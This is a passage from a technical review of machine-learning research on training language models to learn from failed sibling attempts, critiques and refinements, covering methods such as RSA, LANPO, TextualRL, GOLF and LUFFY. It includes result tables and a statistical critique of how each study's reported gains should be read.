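| One round of aggregation, untrained | 56.51 | 36.15 | 44.85 | 27.91 |
| One round of aggregation, trained | – | – | 50.00 | 32.07 |
| RSA | 73.18 | 47.55 | – | – |

All the aggregation methods beat a single attempt by a wide margin. Majority voting is a harder baseline to beat, because it uses the same kind of attempts, though only their final answers. With the smaller model, where both methods had the same eight attempts, untrained aggregation roughly tied with voting. With the larger model, voting used 160 attempts, as many as RSA generates, while the single round of aggregation used only four. RSA beat voting on both tests.

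Refining one attempt ten times, without using any other attempts, gave 53.33% on AIME and 39.17% on HMMT, well below RSA. When Venkatraman and colleagues varied how many solutions the model reads at once, the increase from one to two produced the largest gain. RSA also raised the score of a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.78% to 59.31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

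These gains seem to come mainly from spreading correct solutions that some attempt had already found. On the two math tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed about the same throughout RSA, while the share of solutions that were correct rose toward that level. On programming problems, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell. The gains therefore don't show that models often build a correct solution out of wrong ones, which they would have to do when every attempt in a group has failed.

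The model trained by Zhao and colleagues also stayed within that limit. It answered 50.00% of the AIME problems correctly, but at least one of the eight attempts was correct on 61.38% of them, so perfect selection would have scored higher. The model's advantage over voting was greatest when the most common answer had few votes, which is when a correct minority answer is easiest to miss.

Models can be trained to aggregate attempts. More training on the same problems without aggregation raised the accuracy of single attempts only from 35.68% to 37.19%. Accuracy also depended on the mix of training examples. Zhao and colleagues call a set of attempts hard if its most common answer is wrong. Training on hard sets alone gave 46.06%, and adding every easy set gave 46.70%. Their best mixture had one easy set for every two hard ones. They note that hard sets alone make rewards sparse. All-failed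 groups cause the same problem, but here it affects the training of the aggregator.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach this skill. Venkatraman and colleagues found that training on single answers made RSA work worse on four of five benchmarks. When half of the training prompts also contained four earlier solutions, RSA did better on all five than it did after ordinary training.

Zhao and colleagues show one case in which all the attempts were wrong and the new solution was right. The problem was to find the area of a region in a plane, and the correct answer was 510. The failed attempts gave answers such as 15, 28 and 508. The model derived 510, noted that no other solution agreed, considered switching to 508, and kept its own result. But it may have simply solved the problem again, with the failed attempts as a distraction.

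Combining attempts rarely helped in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Replacing a majority vote with a judge that read the full solutions solved seven more puzzles. Letting the judges also write new solutions from several candidates solved one more.

### When wrong siblings are worse than none

To test whether failed attempts help or distract a model, Farmanfarmaian had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model used in most of the RSA experiments, either read four attempts and write a new solution or solve the problem again without seeing them. The second condition is a control that most aggregation studies lack.

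| Correct attempts among the four | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four attempts were wrong, reading them cut the model's success rate by almost half. This loss rests on about 20 problems where reading the attempts and starting fresh gave different results, and it was only narrowly statistically significant. It appeared on both competitions, and again when Farmanfarmaian generated new responses. When at least one attempt was correct, the model did much better than on a fresh attempt, although the result for exactly one correct attempt was not statistically conclusive. With two or more correct attempts, a simple vote did at least as well.

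The model tended to repeat the answers it read. When it read four wrong attempts and then answered wrongly, its answer matched one of them 84.5% of the time on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT, compared with 37% and 51% by coincidence. It also did less work of its own, writing about 1,700 tokens on average compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt.

Repetition may be only part of the explanation. Showing the model solutions to unrelated problems, about as long as the real ones, lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with a fresh attempt. So a long prompt, or an instruction to work from existing solutions, may do harm regardless of what the solutions contain. Hiding the final answers of the wrong attempts didn't help, though some of those answers still appeared in the reasoning.

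The model can combine parts of two attempts when it is clear which parts it needs. Farmanfarmaian also made up problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each in a different wrong attempt. The model solved 76.7% of these with the attempts and none without them. On competition problems, it isn't clear which parts the model needs. This seems to be the main difficulty, and a critique could help with it.

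The critique would have to do more than label the attempts as wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in a prompt lead models toward errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt clearly marks the solutions as wrong. Extra training and cleaning up the prompt each reduced the effect, but neither brought performance back to the level of solving the problem from scratch.

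Farmanfarmaian's result may exaggerate the harm in reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem 28% of the time on a fresh attempt would rarely fail it eight times in a row. Most all-failed groups come from harder problems, where a fresh attempt is less likely to succeed. Huang and colleagues found that failed siblings helped on problems of that kind, but much less than critiques did. Their explanation is that models may "still struggle to identify which partial ideas are correct".

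Length also limits how many attempts are useful in a prompt. A failed solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, so a prompt with seven other attempts can become very long. Venkatraman and colleagues saw little further gain on most tasks from showing more than three solutions at once, and suggest that the model can't attend well to so much text. In Farmanfarmaian's test on AIME, accuracy after reading only wrong attempts was 25.0% with two attempts, 22.2% with four and 3.7% with eight. Part of this drop may be because problems with eight wrong attempts are likely to be hard.

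### Lessons from past attempts, and leaked answers

*LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects summaries of a model's earlier attempts throughout training and lets the model learn from them. The attempts can be at the same problem or similar ones, and each summary lists useful principles and common pitfalls.

Li and colleagues first tried two simpler versions, and both failed. In one, the model was given the correct answer to a training problem while it was solving it. Its accuracy in training rose sharply, but on test problems it did no better than with GRPO. They call this information leakage, meaning that the model learned to use the answer in its prompt instead of solving the problem. In the other, the model was given correct solutions to different problems but made little use of them.

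How much a leaked answer harms training probably depends on the form of the update. LANPO raises the probability of a successful answer given the whole prompt, including the feedback. If the feedback contains the answer, this rewards copying, which is useless once the answer is gone. Critique-GRPO leaves the feedback out of the update, and it improved test scores even when the feedback included the correct answer. A successful sibling attempt can leak the answer just as the dataset can, but a failed one has no correct final answer to copy.

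To avoid leakage, LANPO never reveals whether a past attempt at the same problem was right. The model must check the attempt step by step and then write a new solution. When LANPO draws on other problems, it uses only summaries from closely related ones. By default, half of the training attempts use no feedback, so the model keeps practising on its own. The table shows average accuracy on four math tests, with no feedback in the prompt.

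| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.79 | 62.27 |
| LANPO, same problem | 44.27 | 64.02 |
| LANPO, related problems | 44.68 | 64.91 |
| LANPO, both | 44.09 | 62.88 |

The model's own attempts at the same problem added about 1.5 to 1.8 points without an outside critique. Combining them with experience from related problems worked worse than using either one alone, so combining two helpful sources doesn't always improve results further. The paper's text gives the combination a score of 47.38 on the smaller model, but its table lists that score for the version with related problems, when the model could also look up summaries during the test.

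Reviewing attempts at the same problem kept the model's token choices the most random during training, while advice from related problems made them the least random. Li and colleagues interpret the higher randomness as broader exploration and the lower randomness as a narrower, better-directed search. Using this experience takes extra computation, because the prompts and answers are longer and the model also has to write the summaries.

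### Treating mixed and unanimous groups differently

LANPO hides the scores of past attempts, while Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, use them to decide what a group can teach. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and edits a set of written instructions that the model receives with every task. The model makes four attempts at each task, and an editor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reads them and proposes changes. What the editor looks for depends on the results:

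- If some attempts succeeded and others failed, it looks for the earliest point at which they behaved differently, and proposes at most one rule based on that contrast.
- If all succeeded, it compares them with other tasks on which all attempts succeeded, and looks for a shared habit worth preserving.
- If all failed, it compares them with other all-failed tasks, and looks for a shared cause. Any remedy it proposes is a hypothesis, because no successful attempt confirms it.

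The editor makes a proposal for a unanimous group only if it finds the same pattern in at least two tasks. It then checks all proposals against evidence from other groups, and the method adopts the new instructions only if they raise the score on separate validation tasks. This protects against plausible but wrong remedies, but it also ignores lessons that apply to only one problem.

Huai and colleagues tested the design on six benchmarks, including web questions, spreadsheets, math and household tasks in a text-based simulation. Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 55.6% to 71.0%. The average was 1.5 points lower without the separate treatment of mixed and unanimous groups.

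The number of attempts per task had a modest effect. The average was already 68.4% with one attempt, when there were no siblings to compare. It rose to 69.7% with two attempts, 71.0% with four, and 71.1% with eight. Most of the improvement therefore came from an outside editor reading individual attempts, and siblings added about 2.6 points.

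## Does a model correct itself better when it sees both?

Huang and colleagues compared critiques, a model's other attempts at the same problem, and both together before they built GOLF, a training method that combines the two. In this comparison, described in an appendix to the GOLF paper, a model that has failed a problem reads the feedback and tries again, without any training. They give the result as their reason for using both sources.

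### The experiment

From OpenR1, a collection of math problems, Huang and colleagues chose 500 that Qwen-3-8B had failed in four attempts out of four. The model then wrote four refinements for each problem with each of four kinds of feedback:

- **"Incorrect" only:** a statement that the current solution is wrong.
- **Failed siblings:** other failed attempts at the same problem, without any analysis of their errors.
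- **Critique:** comments on the current solution from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a much larger model, with the errors and suggested changes.
- **Both:** failed siblings together with critiques.

The paper gives pass@4 over the 500 problems and accuracy over all 2,000 refinements, from which the counts in the table follow.

| Feedback | Pass@4 | Accuracy | Problems solved | Correct refinements | Correct refinements per solved problem |
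|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Failed siblings | 18.80% | 6.65% | 94 | 133 | 1.41 |
| Critique | 27.60% | 17.00% | 138 | 340 | 2.46 |
| Both | 30.40% | 17.55% | 152 | 351 | 2.31 |

Most of the improvement came from the critiques. When the model saw both, it solved 58 more problems and produced 218 more correct refinements than with its other attempts alone, but it solved only 14 more problems and produced only 11 more correct refinements than with the critiques alone.

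### More problems solved, but not more reliably

With mixed feedback, the model solved 14 more problems than with critiques, but its total number of correct refinements rose by only 11. Each additional solved problem needs at least one correct refinement. If the model still solved every problem it had solved with critiques, it must therefore have produced at least three fewer correct refinements on those problems. These counts cast doubt on Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the rise in accuracy as a sign that mixed feedback gives "more consistently correct solutions, not merely more lucky guesses".

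The average number of correct refinements per solved problem also fell, from 2.46 to 2.31. This is weaker evidence, because the newly solved problems are probably the hardest ones, and a problem with one correct refinement out of four lowers the average. With mixed feedback, the model may also have failed on some of the 138 problems and become more reliable on the rest. Results for each problem would settle this, but the paper reports only totals. Its code repository, LuckyyySTA's *GOLF*, lists scripts for training and evaluation but none for this study.

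The siblings therefore seem to have helped the model solve a wider range of problems. The pattern was the same with siblings alone, when the model solved 68% as many problems as it did with critiques but produced only 39% as many correct refinements. For training, solving more problems may be more useful than producing more correct refinements, since a single correct refinement is enough to give an all-failed group a learning signal.

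### How much of the gain could be chance?

Huang and colleagues don't report margins of error, but the published figures allow an estimate. If the critique row and the mixed row came from two separate samples of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference in pass@4, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

√(0.276 × 0.724 / 500 + 0.304 × 0.696 / 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The observed gain is 2.8 points, about one standard error. Two equally good kinds of feedback would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

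The 0.55-point gain in accuracy is even less certain. The same formula with 2,000 refinements per row gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but it assumes that the four refinements of a problem succeed or fail independently. If they did, critiques with an accuracy of 17% would have solved 1 − 0.83^4, or about 53%, of the problems instead of 28%. The successes cluster on the same problems, so the 2,000 refinements contain less information than 2,000 independent ones would. Given the published pass@4 and accuracy, the standard error must be between about 1.8 and 2.1 points, however the successes were spread over the solved problems.

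A paired test could be more sensitive, because both kinds of feedback were tried on the same problems. McNemar's test, which Verma (2026) uses in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a study of retries in programming, counts only the problems on which two conditions have different results. A net gain of 14 problems would be significant at the 5% level if the conditions differed on at most about 44 problems, for example if 29 were solved only with the mixed feedback and 15 only with the critiques. Huang and colleagues do not report a paired test.

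*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), which compares prompting methods on math problems, estimates that ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. If the same factor applies here, pairing would reduce the standard error from 2.9 points to about 2.0, and the gain in pass@4 would still be only 1.4 standard errors.

The advantage of critiques over siblings is much firmer. It is 8.8 points in pass@4, more than three standard errors even without pairing.

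### The missing control

None of the four conditions tests a fresh attempt without feedback, so the study can't show how many of the solved problems needed feedback.

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails all four attempts 41% of the time, so a set of problems the model failed four times includes some that are too hard and some on which it was unlucky. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each of the 500 problems, it would solve 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%, of them in four fresh attempts, close to the 18.8% it solved with failed siblings as feedback.

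If every problem had a 5% chance of success per attempt, accuracy would be 5%, a little below the 6.65% in the table. Varying the chance across problems can match both the accuracy and the pass@4 in the table. For example, if 29% of the problems had a 23% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none, four fresh attempts would give a pass@4 of 18.8% and an accuracy of 6.7%. So the results for siblings are what one might see if the siblings had no effect.

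The critiques also need to be compared with a control of fresh attempts. If success rates in the original collection were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a fresh attempt at a problem with four failures would succeed one time in six, about as often as a refinement with a critique. The true rate is probably lower, because real collections contain more problems that are nearly impossible for a model of this size. Measuring it would have taken 2,000 more answers, the same number used for each of the other conditions.

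This control doesn't affect the difference between critiques alone and mixed feedback. But if fresh attempts do nearly as well as attempts made after seeing failed siblings, the 94 problems in the sibling row are not evidence that siblings contain useful ideas.

Results for Qwen3-8B in *Contextual Drag* make this a real possibility. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, the model was right 56% of the time on a fresh attempt, 31% after reading one wrong solution and 21% after reading two. The wrong solutions came from the strongest open models in the comparison. On 16 problems from HMMT 2024, however, the rates were 22%, 22% and 27%. Qwen3-8B's fresh attempts succeeded less often on this set than on any of the paper's other seven. Perhaps wrong solutions do less damage when the model is unlikely to succeed anyway, which would fit the problems that Huang and colleagues chose.

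### Why is the first row exactly zero?

The "incorrect" condition could have served as a rough substitute for fresh attempts, but none of its 2,000 refinements succeeded. If each had a 5% chance of success, the probability that all would fail would be 0.95^2000, or about 10^−45. Even a 0.15% success rate would give a 95% chance of at least one correct refinement. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of feedback to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it solved 7.05% of the problems it had failed four times.

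The first row may only restate the rule for choosing the problems, which was that they had a pass@4 of zero. Huang and colleagues describe the critiques as lifting pass@4 "from 0% to 27.60%", which suggests that the 0% is a starting point. If so, the row doesn't measure what happens when the model is told that it was wrong.

Another possibility is that the model kept repeating itself. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt. While preparing the programming study, Verma found that retries returned identical programs for this reason, so more attempts could never help. Huang and colleagues don't give the sampling settings for their study.

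Models can also repeat themselves when sampling is random. In Verma's experiments, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar repetition on multiple-choice questions. Models often returned to the same one or two options after repeated feedback, although eliminating wrong options would eventually have led to the right one. Still, this kind of repetition would normally leave some successes among 2,000 tries.

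Either way, zero is a poor baseline. Measured against it, every success in the other rows looks like an effect of the feedback.

### What did the critic know?

Huang and colleagues don't say whether the larger model saw the correct answers when it wrote the critiques. If it did, some critiques may have included the answer. In GOLF's later training on math, the external critique is a single sentence that marks the attempt as wrong and gives the correct answer, because Huang and colleagues considered accurate comments on each step too hard to obtain. The study therefore tests more detailed critiques than GOLF uses for math.

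Even without seeing the answers, a critic with 235 billion parameters can probably solve many of these problems itself. Part of the gain from its critiques would then still come from a stronger model doing the hard step.

Jiang and colleagues took more care to keep the feedback from revealing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was shown the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback on each wrong attempt. A program then replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in full in the feedback. The solver had up to ten tries and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

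On the 2024 AIME, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the 30 problems with this feedback, eight more problems (26.7 percentage points) than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. So a critique can help without stating the final answer, although it may still give away most of the solution.

Yet even the best models scored 15 to 25 points below what Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach on AIME if they used all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to follow clear and accurate feedback. Raising the sampling temperature and rejecting answers the model had already given reduced the gap but didn't close it. If a model can't fully use one good critique, adding several long attempts to the prompt may make its task harder.

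The mixed condition in the GOLF study may also have supplied more critiques than the critique condition, which supplied comments only on the current solution. In GOLF's general training prompts, every failed attempt comes with its own feedback. If the mixed prompts in the study had the same form, the extra critiques could account for some of the 14 additional problems. Isolating the effect of the other attempts would require keeping the critiques the same and changing only whether those attempts appear.

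### Experiments that include fresh attempts

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of self-correction, found that many studies don't compare their methods with strong baselines, such as sampling more responses from the model.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) provides the control, using a design close to that of Huang and colleagues. Its models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For each hard problem, Li and Li chose one failed proof and had the model write four new proofs with each kind of prompt. The error messages came from Lean, so they were accurate but contained no suggestions from a stronger model. The table shows how many problems had at least one valid new proof.

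| Prompt, in addition to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with both | 40 | 12 |

Adding the error message helped Qwen solve 22 more problems when the failed proof was also in the prompt, and eight more when it wasn't. In this sense the two sources complement each other, but most of the benefit came from undoing the harm done by the failed proof. With both in the prompt, Qwen solved 40 problems, no more than with the error message alone or in a fresh attempt. For DeepSeek-Prover, the error message didn't undo any of the harm from the failed proof.

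Li and Li also swapped in material from other problems to see what the models were responding to. With the failed proof in the prompt, Qwen solved 40 problems with the right error message and 26 or 27 with the wrong ones. Without the proof, the right message had no clear advantage, as Qwen solved 41 problems with it and 39 or 47 with the wrong ones. So the content of the message seems to matter mainly when the model can see the proof it refers to. Even then, the benefit came mostly from 50 problems on which the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. This kind of mistake is easy to identify from an error message and has no close equivalent in ordinary math.

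The failed proofs did harm because the models copied them. Qwen reproduced its failed proof in 16.6% of its new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li gave the models a failed proof of another theorem instead, they almost stopped copying. Qwen then solved 42 problems and DeepSeek-Prover solved 33, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the loss.

Each of these prompts contained only one failed attempt, but sibling attempts come in groups. In a second experiment, Li and Li let failures accumulate in the prompt over as many as 64 attempts. They used 11 problems for each model and ran each condition ten times per problem.

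| What the model sees on each attempt | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Earlier failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Earlier failed proofs with their error messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |

The error messages again helped Qwen make use of its failures, but it still did worse than with fresh attempts. With so few problems, the remaining gap of 18 points on Qwen could be due to chance, but the gap of about 51 points on DeepSeek-Prover is too large for that. The prompts with failures and error messages also averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt.

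Verma's programming study shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try, then had up to eight retries on the tasks it had failed. When it could see the failed program and the test that had exposed the error, its total rose to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. When the retries were fresh attempts instead, its total rose to 74.9%. Showing the model the failed program and telling it only that the program had failed also gave 68.8%, so the details of the test result added nothing measurable.

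Across six model configurations, the loss from seeing a failed program shrank as success on the first try increased. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% with test feedback and 82.0% with fresh attempts, a difference well within chance. Verma's explanation is that all the models stay close to their earlier program, but a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point. This gives little reason to expect a small loss in all-failed groups, where even a strong model may have started badly in all eight attempts.

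Retries can also solve more problems than fresh attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) compares fresh attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 2025 AIME with pairs of attempts, in which the model tries again after being told that its first attempt failed. With the same total number of attempts, the pairs solved more problems when the total was large but did slightly worse when it was small.

None of these experiments repeats the one by Huang and colleagues, whose critiques came from a much larger model and could explain the mathematics, which Lean error messages and failed tests rarely do. Critiques that explain the mathematics may well beat fresh attempts, and their advantage over siblings in the GOLF study is hard to explain by chance. The case for adding siblings to these critiques rests on 14 problems out of 500. Huang and colleagues' ablations after training test the combination separately.

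## How does GOLF build both sources into training?

During training, GOLF applies the idea behind the 500-problem comparison. When the model fails a problem, it writes new answers after seeing its failed attempts and their critiques. Training then makes it more likely to give the successful new answers when it sees only the problem. GOLF also trains the model to use the feedback, on the theory that it learns more from better answers.

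### One training step

For each problem, GOLF does the following:

1. The model writes eight attempts.
2. A judge or a program gives each attempt a reward of 0 or 1 and a critique.
3. GOLF puts the problem, all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt.
4. The same model writes eight refinements in response to this prompt, and the judge or program scores them.
5. If the average reward of the original attempts is below 1/8, GOLF injects one successful refinement, chosen at random, in place of a random failed attempt.
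6. The model learns from both groups. The update treats the first group as answers to the problem alone and the refinements as answers to the prompt with feedback.

The average of eight rewards of 0 or 1 is below 1/8 only when all eight are 0. GOLF therefore injects refinements only into groups where every attempt failed, although Huang and colleagues describe the rule more generally as a threshold of 1/N for groups with low rewards.

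Suppose that all eight attempts fail and two of the eight refinements succeed.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts before injection | eight 0s | all 0 |
| Attempts after injection | one 1, seven 0s | 7/8 for the refinement, −1/8 for each failure |
| Refinements | two 1s, six 0s | 3/4 for each success, −1/4 for each failure |

The first group thus gets a training signal, as in Critique-GRPO. The injected text also stays in the refinement group, so the model trains on it twice, once as an answer to the problem alone and once as an answer to the prompt with feedback.

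If all eight refinements fail too, neither group contributes anything. How often this happens depends on how much the feedback helps. For a problem with a 2% chance of success per attempt, eight more ordinary attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time. If the feedback raised the chance to 10%, eight refinements would do so 57% of the time.

In GOLF, the model writes refinements for every problem with at least one failed attempt. When only some of the attempts in a group fail, the refinements are used only to train the model to refine. Writing refinements roughly doubles the number of answers the model produces in training. When no attempt fails, the third step has nothing to collect, and the paper doesn't specify what GOLF does then.

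Critique-GRPO also adds a successful refinement to a failed group, but it bases each refinement on one attempt and one critique. According to LuckyyySTA's repository, GOLF's code builds on AMPO, an earlier method in which several teacher models guide training. In GOLF, the model being trained writes all the refinements itself, so no teacher writes solutions.

### The refinement prompt

The prompt for chat tasks contains the user's request, then the failed responses, each with its score and critique, and then instructions to avoid the responses' mistakes, keep their strengths and combine their best parts. The model must output only the new response, with no introduction such as "Improved Response:" or closing notes, so that it also reads as an answer to the request alone.

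The math prompt includes the correct answer after each attempt, with instructions to find where the attempt goes wrong, keep the valid steps and build a complete solution. To discourage copying, it also includes an instruction to derive the solution through real reasoning, not by working backwards from the answer.

Nothing enforces this instruction. As in the sphere example, a refinement that ends with the copied answer gets a reward of 1, and GOLF may then inject that refinement.

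Training on refinements adds to the risk. When the model learns from the refinement group, the correct answer is in the prompt, so the update can reward copying, as happened in one of the failed early versions of *LANPO*. Huang and colleagues don't report how many successful math refinements contain sound reasoning.

Prompt length is a practical problem. The math settings limit answers to 6,144 tokens and prompts to 8,192. If the prompt limit also applies to refinement prompts, eight failed attempts fit only if they average about 1,000 tokens or less, and two attempts of the maximum length don't fit. The paper doesn't explain which attempts GOLF drops or shortens. Its case study, on why AI should not replace humans, uses four candidates.

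That case study shows how hard it is to tell the two sources apart. The refined list includes the economic effects of automation, which the model could have taken from either source, because one candidate had covered them and the critique of another had named them. The refined list also says that work gives people meaning and purpose. One candidate had listed "job fulfillment and purpose", and none of the critiques mentioned it, so this idea probably came from that candidate.

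### A different critique for each kind of task

GOLF uses the same algorithm for four kinds of task, but its external critiques differ greatly in what they tell the model.

| Task | Source of the critique | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A judge model | Strengths, weaknesses and suggested changes |
| Math | The dataset | The attempt is wrong, and the correct answer |
| Following instructions | A program that checks each requirement | Which requirements the response met or missed |
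| Code | Running the program | Error messages and failed tests |

For chat, the judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, compares each response with a reference response by GPT-4o. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the trained model's response and 0 otherwise, so a failed response is one that lost to GPT-4o's, not necessarily a wrong answer. The judge also writes the critique, with instructions not to mention the reference or copy its content. It can still use the reference to identify what a response lacks, so some of the help in the critiques may come indirectly from GPT-4o.

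The judge's instructions also identify the reference response and describe it as high-quality, and the reference always comes second. These cues could bias the judge, although the instructions tell it not to favour a position or a longer answer.

In math, every failed attempt at a problem gets the same critique, because the correct answer is the same for all of them. The model has to find the errors itself by comparing the attempts with each other and with the answer.

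For each type of instruction-following requirement, Huang and colleagues wrote a function that turns the checker's result into an exact message. If a request calls for at least 60 different words and the response has 41, the message gives both numbers. It is always accurate about the requirement, but it doesn't measure whether the response is otherwise good.

### Learning to do without the feedback

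An injected refinement is off-policy, like those in Critique-GRPO. Suppose a critique suggests a substitution that simplifies an equation. The model may begin the substitution with a probability of 0.8 with this hint but only 0.008 without it, and training has to raise the probability without the hint.

The standard correction for such a mismatch is importance sampling. It weights each token by a ratio:

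u = probability of the token without the feedback / probability of the token with the feedback

Both probabilities also depend on the problem and the text so far. The numerator comes from the model as it is being updated, and the denominator comes from the model that wrote the refinement. In the example, u = 0.008/0.8 = 0.01.

The ratio corrects for feedback making some tokens more common. But these are often the tokens the model most needs to learn. If u were the weight, the start of the substitution would count only 1% as much as a token whose probability the feedback didn't change.

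GOLF therefore replaces u with

f(u) = u / (u + 0.1)

Critique-GRPO uses the same function, with the token's probability without feedback in place of u. The function comes from LUFFY, a method that Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, developed for learning from the solutions of a stronger model. Its effect is easier to see in the update than in the formula. A token's term in the training objective is its advantage times f(u). By the chain rule, a small change in the model changes f(u) by f′(u) times the change in u, where

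f′(u) = 0.1 / (u + 0.1)²

The bottom of the ratio is fixed, so the change in u is u times the change in the logarithm of the token's probability. The push on that logarithm is therefore the advantage multiplied by

0.1u / (u + 0.1)²

| u | Weight without reshaping | Weight with reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

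Reshaping gives a token with u = 0.01 the same weight as one with u = 1, which would otherwise get a hundred times more. Tokens that the feedback made about ten times as likely get the most weight. Extremely unlikely tokens still get little, which limits how strongly training pushes the model to imitate text far from anything it would write by itself.

The reshaped weight never exceeds 0.25, while the tokens of ordinary attempts start with a weight of 1, so the upward and downward pushes in GRPO no longer balance. In an all-failed group with one injected refinement, GRPO pushes the model away from its failures more strongly than toward the success if all the answers are equally long. The upward push is at most 0.25 × 7/8, or about 0.22 per token, while the seven failures together push down with 7 × 1/8, or about 0.88.

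### Where the reshaping came from, and how well it works

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 math problems. Each group had seven of the model's own attempts and one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They compared several versions on six math tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Eight of the model's own attempts | 45.5 |
| Seven of its own and one by DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4 |
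| The same, with reshaping | 47.8 |
| The same, without the limit on update size for the model's own attempts | 50.1 |

Adding expert solutions helped only when the update was reshaped for them. Without reshaping, training mostly reinforced the parts of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to which the model already assigned high probability, and the model's outputs soon became very predictable. Reshaping the update for the model's own attempts, with no expert solutions, lowered the score from 45.5 to 42.0, so reshaping seems to help specifically with unfamiliar text.

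LUFFY also shows that injection can help on hard problems. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a harder problem set, rewards fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY.

The constant 0.1 also comes from LUFFY, where it worked best among five values between 0.05 and 0.5. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced LUFFY for comparison, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and chose 0.1 as well. But both chose it for solutions from outside the model, and GOLF's input to the function differs from LUFFY's.

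LUFFY sets the ratio's denominator to 1, so u is the model's own probability for the token. This avoids computing DeepSeek-R1's probabilities, which is difficult because the two models may split text into tokens differently. GOLF's refinements come from the model itself, and its paper uses the full ratio.

The difference matters for tokens that are unlikely with or without feedback. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 in both cases, perhaps because it is one of many ways to begin a sentence. LUFFY's version gives it a weight of 0.22, close to the maximum, even though the feedback did not change its probability. In GOLF, u = 1 and the weight is 0.083. If the feedback had raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.9, GOLF's weight would be 0.23. Using the full ratio concentrates learning on the tokens that the feedback made more likely.

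That is a good reason to prefer the full ratio, but the closest experiment found that it worked worse than a simpler one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. During training, the model often wrote its answers with part of a grading checklist in the prompt, and it had to learn to write them without it. They tried three ratios:

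| Top of the ratio | Bottom of the ratio | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checklist | Without the checklist | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Without the checklist | With the checklist | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| With the checklist | With the checklist | 45.7 | 55.7 |

The model had scored 23.4 and 48.0 before training. On two other medical tests, the three versions scored within a point of each other. The ratio in the first row starts at 1 for every token, so unfamiliar tokens get full weight from the beginning. The ratio in the second row has the same form as GOLF's. It is the correct one in theory, but Zhou and colleagues explain that it makes updates noisier.

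This experiment didn't use LUFFY's reshaping, which might have fixed the second version. Huang and colleagues don't test GOLF without reshaping or with a different ratio, so it is unclear whether their choice is best for refinements.

### Testing the design

Huang and colleagues did test two other parts of the design, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five chat and writing tests. In one variant, the model learned to imitate successful refinements instead of learning from them through injection and advantages. The other injected the highest-reward refinement into every group, whether or not the model had solved the problem itself. The table also includes plain GRPO with the same judge. The last column leaves out AlpacaEval, on which GOLF scored 69.67 and the other versions scored between 39 and 47.

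| Training | Average of five tests | Average without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GOLF | 49.55 | 44.5 |
| GOLF with imitation of refinements | 36.14 | 35.4 |
| GOLF with injection into every group | 35.99 | 34.8 |
| GRPO with 8 attempts | 38.84 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with 16 attempts | 41.08 | 39.7 |

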